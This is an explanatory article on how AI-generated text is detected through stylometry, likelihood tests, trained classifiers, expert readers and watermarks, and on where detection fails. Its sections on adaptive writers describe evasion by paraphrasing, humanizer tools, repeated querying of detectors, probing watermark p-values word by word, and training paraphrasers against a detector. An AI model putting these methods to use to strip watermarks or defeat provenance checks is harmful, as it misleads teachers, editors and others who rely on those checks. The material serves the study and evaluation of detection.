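# Limits of detecting AI-generated text when writers adapt to the detectors

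## What does it mean to detect AI-generated text, and what changes when the writer adapts?

AI text detection is the attempt to determine whether a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude produced a piece of writing. Teachers use it on homework, scientific journals on submissions, and online platforms on posts that may come from automated accounts. Detection has also been a legal matter in the EU since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began requiring providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. In many of these settings, writers have a reason to hide their use of AI, so a detector's performance depends partly on what they do to avoid detection.

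### Where a signal can come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). It adds that token to the text, then computes new probabilities for the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that has got as far as "cold and". A model would almost never continue it with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and a random number determines which of those two appears.

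A model's word probabilities can reveal that a text is machine-written, because training makes the model favor certain words and constructions. Anthropic mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly" as examples. Nobody added these patterns as markers. A style-based detector looks for such patterns in the text alone, using either word statistics or features learned from examples.

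The random draw can also carry a signal, called a watermark, but only if the provider arranges it. In the design that Anthropic describes, a secret key and the last few words replace the ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who holds the key can check whether the choices in a text fit the key better than chance would explain. A watermark needs places where the model has a real choice, which it doesn't have after "2 + 2 =".

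A provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and check suspect texts against it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their system compares a suspect text with every stored output and flags it if the closest match passes a set threshold. Because the search compares content, rewording a text does less to hide it. With 15 million stored outputs, the system found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% with only one million stored outputs, and the system worked poorly on very short passages.

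The drawbacks of a log are mostly practical. It puts users' private exchanges with the model at risk, and it cannot cover open models that people run on their own computers. Only the model's owner can keep one, although *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, suggests that parties to a lawsuit might request access. Watermarks also depend on the provider. A teacher who has only the essay must rely on its style.

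### Four questions that people confuse

Detecting AI-generated text can mean determining whether AI wrote a text, whether AI helped with it, whether a particular model wrote it, or whether a particular person wrote it. A detector that does well on one of these questions may be no use for another, and much of the disagreement over whether detection works comes from confusing them.

If a model contributed 100 words to a 400-word essay, the essay counts as AI-generated when the threshold is a fifth of the tokens, but as human when it is half. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found that detection studies often don't state their threshold, which makes their results hard to compare. They recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts, some alone and some with a model, and logged every edit and prompt. Detectors often did well under one definition of AI text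 and poorly under others.

Detectors can be much worse at catching text that a model has rewritten than text it wrote from scratch. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and general web writing) and asked four open models to write a new text on the same topic as each one, and to rewrite the original without changing its meaning. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the human originals, the two best detectors caught 91.2% and 93.5% of the new texts, but only 30.8% and 15.1% of the rewritten ones. The models had not been told to evade detection, and the rewriting instruction resembled what an ordinary user might ask for when polishing a draft. A teacher who bans all AI help would call these low rates a failure, while one who allows polishing might be relieved.

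*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested whether AI-edited prose shows the same traits as AI-written prose in a weaker form, using 45,000 human and AI texts and 273,420 texts that a model had edited. Editing mainly changed lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, which had contributed little to telling AI writing from human writing. A low score from an ordinary detector is therefore poor evidence that a writer had only a little help from AI.

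A watermark tests whether a particular model was involved in a text. Anthropic's key, for example, can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result does not show that a human wrote the text, because text from another company's model would carry a different watermark or none.

To decide whether a particular person wrote something, an examiner needs that person's earlier writing for comparison. Dycke and colleagues treat this as a separate detection task, which compares a text with the named author's writing instead of with human writing in general. An AI detector may not help someone whose name appears on a letter they didn't write, because a forgery typed by a human should pass. It may also flag a genuine letter that its sender drafted with a chatbot.

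### Measuring the errors

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score above the cutoff, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that do. Raising the cutoff can lower both rates. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a program that flags every text has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%.

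To avoid choosing a cutoff, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. A detector can have a high AUROC but perform poorly at low false positive rates, because rates between 0 and 1% take up only one hundredth of the plot's width. It could catch no AI text at false positive rates below 1%, catch all of it at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

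More realistically, suppose that 5% of human writers have such a regular style that the detector scores their writing above every AI text, and that it ranks all other writing correctly. Its AUROC is 0.95. But any cutoff strict enough to hold the false positive rate to 1% is above the scores of all the AI texts, so the detector catches none of them.

Real detectors show a milder form of this effect. In Perrone and Romano's tests, Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that caught 30.8%, had a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.874 on human texts that models had rewritten. Krishna and colleagues found that DetectGPT, an older, related detector, caught none of the texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a false positive rate of 1%, so they relaxed the cutoff until it flagged 20% of human texts. It then caught 26.5% of the AI-generated continuations of Wikipedia passages, compared with the 20% that random flagging would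 have caught.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a revised AUROC that gives most weight to low false positive rates. Krishna and colleagues prefer to fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the detection rate there, though they say even 1% is probably too high in practice. The Brookings Institution takes the same view of uses such as spam filtering and education in its guide to watermarking and detection.

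### What a flag is worth

When AI wrote only a small share of the texts, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the 189 flagged essays are human-written.

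If AI writes 10% of the essays instead, the same detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91% of the flags are correct. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of texts written by AI, which the person reading the result seldom knows. To be about as reliable when AI writes only 1% of the essays, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.1%.

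Evasion lowers the share of flags that are correct. Suppose AI still writes 1% of the essays, but its users learn to rewrite them and the detection rate drops from 90% to 30%. The detector now flags 30 AI essays and the same 99 human ones. Fewer than one flag in four is correct, and people who wrote their own work make up a larger share of the accused.

On 31 January 2023, while schools were arguing about ChatGPT and homework, OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English samples and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. For 10,000 texts, 10% of them written by AI, those rates would yield 260 correct flags and 810 false ones. Rates on ordinary homework may have been different. Krishna and colleagues, who set the cutoff for a 1% false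 positive rate, found that the classifier caught 30.0% of GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia passages and 40.5% of its long answers to questions, before any attempt to disguise the text.

OpenAI was open about the classifier's limits at launch. Jan Leike, then head of its alignment team, told reporters that the method "will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI warned against relying on the classifier for texts under 1,000 characters, for code or for languages other than English. It also acknowledged that people could edit AI text to evade the classifier, and that detection might not have the advantage in the long term even with retraining on successful attacks. On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the tool, citing its low accuracy, and said that it was researching better provenance techniques, which record where a text came from. In 2024 it explained why it had built a text watermark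 and chosen not to release it, as Nemecek and colleagues recount. It did not announce watermarking for text until October 2026, when the EU's rules were in force. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

### How far the writer will go

Published detection rates nearly always assume, explicitly or not, something about how hard the writer tries to avoid detection. Benchmarks that compare human texts with direct model output measure performance in the easiest case, where the writer pastes the output unchanged.

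A slightly more careful writer changes the text without seeing the detector's output. They may swap words by hand, translate the text into another language and back, or run it through a second model or a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Research on watermarks commonly assumes this kind of attacker, whom *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) calls uninformed.

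A writer who can submit drafts to a detector and see its verdicts can keep rewriting until one passes. If each rewrite has a one-in-five chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row all fail is about 11%. Krishna and colleagues did not test this attack because it requires access to the detector, but they expected it to be stronger against public detectors. More detailed output than a pass-or-fail verdict helps the attacker further. Some watermark detectors return a p-value, the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as high by chance. An attacker can remove a word, see how the p-value changes, and estimate how much that word contributes to the watermark signal, which shows which words to replace.

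The most determined opponents train a model against the detector. Perrone and Romano cite GradEscape, a 2025 system that trains a small paraphrasing model using either the detector's internal signals or an imitation of the detector built from its outputs. Training the model is laborious, but once someone has done it, others can use it without any skill. Writers who query a detector or train against it are adaptive attackers because they change the text, or the model that produces it, in response to what the detector does.

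A detector's success against one of these opponents is weak evidence of how it will do against the next. The searchable log, for example, found most texts after a single paraphrase. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) tested the same kind of log against repeated paraphrasing, using the model that Krishna and colleagues had built. The log still worked after one round, but after five rounds, with the attacker keeping the best version, its accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The text had become only slightly less fluent by an automatic measure. Conversely, a detector that fails every time against a purpose-trained model may still catch most people who paste in generated text unchanged.

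Providers partly determine what kind of evaders they face by deciding who may use their detectors. OpenAI is opening its text watermark detector to researchers first. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would offer a detection interface. This would let people check suspicious texts, but it could also let evaders test their rewrites.

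## How do detectors recognise machine writing that carries no watermark?

Without a watermark or a log of the model's output, a detector can use only the text itself. The oldest methods measure features such as the frequency of common words and the length of sentences. Likelihood tests use a language model to compute how probable the text is, and trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from AI text using large numbers of examples of both.

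### Counting words and sentences

Scholars developed stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, largely to work out who wrote disputed texts. They often counted function words such as "the", "of" and "upon", which appear in writing on any topic and which writers rarely choose deliberately. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to attribute the disputed Federalist Papers to James Madison, who wrote "upon" much less often than Alexander Hamilton did.

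An AI detector can look for a language model's writing style using the same measures that describe a human author's. The use of function words reflects grammatical habits, while the average length of sentences and the variation in their length reflect rhythm and complexity. A common measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is useful only for comparing texts of similar length. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs, is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59.

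Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) and reading grade in human and AI texts of similar length. Human product reviews had an average ratio of 0.79 and a reading grade of 7.4. Reviews from the four AI models tested had ratios of 0.85 to 0.89 and grades of 9.6 to 14.1, so they repeated fewer words and were harder to read.

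These differences did not hold for every kind of text. In novels, the type-token ratios were nearly the same (0.51 for humans and 0.52 to 0.56 for the models). The human novels had an implausible average reading grade of 44.8 because some old ones lacked full stops and the formula treated a whole excerpt as one sentence. In résumés, the human texts had the higher reading grade, so a detector that learned from reviews to associate a high grade with AI would misjudge many human résumés.

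### Measuring how probable the text is

A language model can compute how likely each token is in a text that someone else wrote. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest likelihood test, which averages the log-probabilities and treats a high average (that is, low surprise) as a sign of AI, since models tend to choose likely words more often than people do.

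The average probability of a passage's words is an unreliable sign of machine writing because some texts are predictable whoever writes them. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead compared a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. They expected almost any small change to a model's own output to make the text less likely under that model, while changes to a human passage would make it more likely about as often as less likely.

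To produce the altered versions, a second model, T5, removes two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone and fills in the gaps. The model suspected of writing the passage then computes the log-probability of the original and of each altered version, typically 100 of them. The detector calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the original passage and x′ stands for the altered versions. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities and flags the passage if the answer exceeds a cutoff.

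Suppose an AI passage has a log-probability of −210 and three altered versions have −218, −220 and −222. Their average is −220, so the drop d is 10, or 5 after dividing by their standard deviation of 2. Suppose a human passage has a log-probability of −260 and its altered versions have −255, −262 and −263. Their average is −260, so d is zero. The test uses only the drop, so the human passage's lower starting probability doesn't affect the result.

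The value of d approximates how sharply the log-probability curves around a text. It is positive at the top of a hill, where every step leads down, and close to zero on an even slope, where the steps up and down cancel out. Mitchell and colleagues show that d is approximately half the negative trace of the Hessian, where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-probability along each dimension. Because words have no derivatives, the researchers treat small changes of wording as small movements in a continuous space of meanings.

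DetectGPT achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of this kind. The basic version needs probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not supply. It must also score every altered version of the passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) needs less computation because it compares the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position instead of rewriting the passage.

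Detection is also harder without access to the prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply suited the request, but "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unlikely to appear together without that prompt. A simple likelihood test would therefore classify the text as human writing.

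Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two similar models. It divides the text's average surprise by the surprise that one would expect from a machine writing in the same context:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The numerator, the log-perplexity, is the average of −log p₁(word) over the words in the text, where p₁ is the first model's probability. The denominator, the log-cross-perplexity, measures how surprising the first model's predictions are under the second. At each position, it sums −log p₂(v) over every word v in the vocabulary, weighted by p₁(v), then averages these sums over the text. A low ratio means that the actual words were less surprising than expected from the context, which suggests that a machine wrote them.

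The capybara text had an average surprise of 2.20, well above the mean for both human and AI writing, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the cutoff of 0.901. The denominator must therefore have been about 3.0. A hypothetical human paragraph on an everyday topic might have an average surprise of 2.0 and a denominator of 2.0. Its words would be less surprising than the capybara text's, but its score would be 1.0, close to the human average, so Binoculars would correctly classify it as human.

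Hans and colleagues reported that the detector Binoculars detected over 90% of the news, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any examples. But it flags text that a language model would be likely to produce, which can include human writing that the model has memorised. It flagged three of the 11 famous texts they tried, including the US Constitution. They did not test whether writers could deliberately evade it.

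### Training a classifier

Developers train a classifier by adjusting a neural network until it can separate labelled examples of human and machine writing. OpenAI used this method for the detector it later withdrew, so the method alone does not guarantee good results. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, attribute most of their detector's improvement to the choice of examples. They work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector.

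To train its detector, one company began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when AI text was rare, and set aside 4 million for testing. For each human text used in training, a language model writes an AI counterpart, called a synthetic mirror. For an essay, the model might first suggest a title and then write a new essay of the same length with that title. For a review, it is given the business's name and the star rating. Without this pairing, the detector might learn to associate AI text with certain topics or lengths, which would not help it judge a student's essay on an assigned topic. The company also removes giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

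Adding more random pairs stopped helping at roughly 40,000 examples per type of text, because most were too easy to teach the network anything. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network over the large pool of human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They generated a mirror for each one, added both to the training set and retrained the network, repeating the process until the network stopped improving. This method, called hard negative mining, lowered the overall false positive rate on the texts they had set aside from 2.29% to 0.02%, and the rate on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%.

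This procedure searches for human texts that the network wrongly flags, but not for AI texts that it misses. The resulting detector could therefore flag few human texts but miss more AI texts of unfamiliar kinds.

It is hard to tell exactly which features such a network uses. In a collection from 2023 to 2025 that included AI rewrites, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's scores rose with the share of long words and with the share of words on a standard academic list. The correlations are moderate, about 0.34 and 0.35, and AI rewriting may add such words. These correlations suggest that the features of classical stylometry account for part of the score, but far from all of it.

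Commercial detectors are also hard to classify by method. The first version of GPTZero used perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes the 2026 version as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text, while Epoch AI, a research group, says it still relies on perplexity and burstiness.

### An independent comparison

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with an open RoBERTa classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They declared no financial interest in the results. They used 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For every human text, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a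 counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length.

At a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and RoBERTa 95%. Depending on which model wrote the AI texts, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them, GPTZero 0.3% to 2.9% and Originality.ai 2.7% to 37.3%. GPTZero missed fewer texts than Pangram from three of the four models, but it had more false positives. RoBERTa missed few AI texts, but only because it flagged nearly every text it was given.

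By a standard rule of thumb, finding no errors in 1,992 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

To give each detector its best chance, Jabarian and Imas also chose the cutoff for each genre that maximised the difference between its detection rate and its false positive rate. The first figure in each table cell is the false positive rate, and the second is the highest share of AI texts missed for any of the four models, both in percent.

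| Genre (average human length) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.4 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 30.6 / 51.0 |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 0.8 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 7.0 | 2.2 / 4.5 | 51.8 / 33.0 |
| Blogs (199 words) | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 64.9 / 29.0 |
| News (460 words) | 0.1 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 77.8 / 14.3 |
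| Résumés (790 words) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 12.5 |
| Novels (967 words) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 53.2 / 22.3 |

The commercial detectors generally did worse on short texts, which contain less evidence. The figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the cutoffs were chosen using the same texts that the detectors classified. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user could not find such values.

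Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages under 50 words, about 160 for each model. Pangram's highest false positive rate was 2.5% and GPTZero's was 3.3%, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Pangram missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4 and GPTZero missed 44%, but these rates appear to come from only nine passages, with two misses for Pangram and four for GPTZero.

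The humanizer test ran every AI text through StealthGPT at its default setting. Depending on the genre and the model, Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of the texts, Originality.ai 2% to 21%, and GPTZero 26% to 77%. StealthGPT was the only humanizer in the test, and it was not tailored to any one detector. It also sometimes damaged the text. One rewritten news story blamed a bill's failure on "a recent court loss" when the state senate had voted it down.

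Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" for choosing a detector. Like Krishna and colleagues, they hold every detector to the same false positive rate and compare how much AI text each one misses, but they let the institution choose the rate. A school might set a strict cap, while a website looking for fake reviews might accept more false positives.

With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of the AI texts from any model, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed only 0.2% to 2.9%. Its results changed so sharply because its false positive rate was 0.71% at every cutoff tested between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A cap of 0.01% was also tried, but the corpus was too small to test it, because one error in 1,992 human texts gives a rate of 0.05%.

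GPTZero objects that the study used the wrong output from its system, an average of sentence scores instead of the probability for the whole document. It repeated the test using the document's predicted class and reported a false positive rate of 0.05% for both GPTZero and Pangram, with detection rates of 99.3% and 98.9% respectively. However, it used a December 2025 version of its own detector, while the Pangram labels were those in use when the original data were collected. The objection is a good reason to distrust the study's result for GPTZero under the strict cap, but a rerun by the company that sells GPTZero is weak evidence that it is the better detector.

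### Tests on newer models

The newest models in the Chicago study date from the first half of 2025, but several tests from 2026 cover later ones. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of AI-written pages in search results, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This was only a check on the study's tools, and a sample of 200 cannot rule out an error rate of 1%.

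In June 2026, Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors and on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. When the models wrote from a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, Pangram missed none of the 297 AI passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When Epoch AI instead showed the models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the resulting texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

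General-purpose models can now detect machine writing too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed models match trained detectors and rarely flag human writing. One of them, OpenAI's Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

Results on scientific writing are much less encouraging. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and, for each of several model versions, 400 AI-rewritten abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract (0.02%), but it labelled 26.5% to 45.2% of the AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. This share also varied strongly with the model version. The rewritten abstracts began as human writing, which makes them harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch.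 Even so, the results show that a detector with a very low false positive rate can still miss many AI-rewritten texts.

A detector's error rate also depends on which labels count as detecting AI. Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human and partly AI. On college admissions essays, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted too.

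Pangram's *An AI detector that actually works* gives accuracies of 99.8% on Claude Opus 5 and 99.6% on GPT-5.6, but these figures come from the company's own tests. The company also claims only one mistaken flag in 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). That claim came up in a dispute over Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza denies using AI to write it. Even if the company's error rate is right, the chance that this flag is wrong also depends on how many entrants used AI.

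### Readers who can tell

Some people can detect AI-generated text about as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed freelancers 300 English non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. For each article, the readers judged whether AI had written it, rated their confidence and explained their decision in writing. They never learned which answers were wrong.

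Four readers who seldom used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch but also flagged about half of the human ones. That is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well.

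These five experts judged all 300 articles. Their majority verdict flagged no human articles and missed one AI article, written by OpenAI's o1-pro. On the same articles, Pangram caught 98% of the AI texts and flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85.3% and flagged 0.7%, and Binoculars, at its less strict cutoff, caught 66.7% and flagged 1.3%. Pangram and GPTZero provided free access to their tools for the study.

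The five experts differed widely in accuracy, which their majority verdict does not show. One caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, mainly because contractions and slang seemed human. In the last batch, for which o1-pro was told to avoid the clues the experts had listed, that reader caught none of the articles, while the other four each caught between 86.7% and 100%. An institution that hires a single expert could therefore get much worse results than the majority verdict did.

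Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1% of the explanations. Sentence structure appeared in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. The experts noticed words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article's author. One expert noticed recurring names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Readers without this experience tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, and wrongly believed that humans make fewer grammatical errors than AI.

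Russell and colleagues also gave the experts' clues to GPT-4o and asked it to judge the articles. At best, it caught 78% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. *Frontier models need only one text* reports much better results for the models of late 2026.

### Why newer models still stand out

A language model first learns to predict human text. Companies then train it to give answers that people rate as helpful, which rewards a clear, complete and agreeable style whether or not most people write that way. This second stage can give a more capable model habits that are just as recognisable as a weaker model's. Without it, one might expect better models to write more like humans and be harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on human feedback might help explain why detectability does not simply fall as models grow, though they did not test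 this.

Models from different companies share habits that detectors can recognise. Three of the experts in Russell and colleagues' study had never used Claude but caught at least 96.7% of its articles. Emi and Spero found that the detector Pangram caught more than 99.6% of texts by seven open models absent from its training data, at a false positive rate of 1%. Models may share some of these habits because they learn from each other's output.

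Epoch AI's imitation test also fits this explanation. The same models wrote on the same topics with and without an author's style to copy, and almost all of the texts that went undetected were imitations. The models could evidently write less recognisably, but did not do so by default.

Detectors that aren't updated do worse on newer models. In Russell and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught all 30 articles by GPT-4o but only 22 of 30 by the newer o1-pro. At its stricter cutoff, it caught 29 by GPT-4o and three by o1-pro. DetectGPT's AUROC on Wikipedia passages fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for the much larger GPT-NeoX, though neither model had been trained to be helpful. Commercial detectors avoid much of this decline because their makers retrain them on new models. Their steady results show that text from newer models still has recognisable patterns, but not that the patterns stay the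 same or that an old detector would find them.

The difference may also shrink because people start to write more like AI. The Week quotes Slate writer Alex Kirshner, who worries about having absorbed a chatbot's way of thinking and now runs drafts through the detector Pangram and rewrites sentences to sound less like AI.

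## How does a watermark get into text, and how is it read?

To watermark text, the provider changes how its model draws each token, so that the choices match a secret key more often than chance would explain. This doesn't depend on machine writing being different from human writing. In the three best-known designs, the software combines the key with the last few tokens at each step and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The designs differ in how they use this number.

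Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers from the text alone, so a watermark detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Likelihood tests such as Binoculars, by contrast, have to compensate for the missing prompt.

### Favouring half of the vocabulary

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the hash to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In their simplest version, the previous token determines the split, the two lists are equally long, and the model may draw only from the green one. The lists change at every step, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "looks". About half the tokens in a human text will be green by chance, so the probability that 20 in a row are green is about one in a million.

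This strict rule damages text where only one word fits. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model can't write it if it is on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every green token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. Setting δ = 2 multiplies each green token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales the weights to add up to 1.

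If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the soft rule raises "overcast" to 88%. But if "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the rule raises the combined probability of the green alternatives only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The rule therefore mostly affects choices on which the model is undecided. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse.

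To read the watermark, a detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If the writer knew nothing about the lists, each token is like a coin flip. In a text of T tokens, one would expect T/2 green ones, with a variance of T/4, because each flip contributes 1/4. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count, G, is above the expected one:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 90,000 times. A cutoff of 130 green tokens would give a false positive rate of about 0.001%, compared with the 1% at which researchers often compare style-based detectors. The probability that a flagged text is watermarked still depends on what share of the tested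 texts are watermarked.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested the soft rule on about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens, written by a small open model. The passages had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, and typically included human text that the model had memorised.

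Those false positive rates assume that the coin flips are independent, which may not be true when text repeats. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains another green token every time it repeats the name. Counting each pair of tokens only once corrects for this. *Claude now watermarks its text*, an explainer on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, warns of similar problems with tables, reference lists and stock descriptions of methods. It calls for measuring error rates on real scientific writing, where the theoretical rate might not hold.

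### Replacing the random number

A watermark can also leave the model's probabilities as they are. Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described such a design in November 2022, while working at OpenAI. He gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). For each possible next token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1. The model supplies the token's probability, p. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

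r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". In another context, "overcast" might have an r of 0.6, which would raise its value to 0.43, and the software would pick it.

Over many contexts, "overcast" is chosen exactly 60% of the time. Picking the token with the highest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the one with the lowest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. When several such events are pending, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so each token's chance of being chosen is its probability, p.

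The chosen tokens still tend to have high values of r, and a detector can measure this by adding up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the text. In text without the watermark, each token contributes 1 on average. When the model has two equally likely words to choose from, the software takes the one with the higher r, and the average contribution is 1.5. With four equally likely words it is about 2.1, and with only one possible word it stays at 1. A text with 200 two-way choices would score about 300, compared with 200 for unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is about 14, so the two scores are about seven standard deviations apart.

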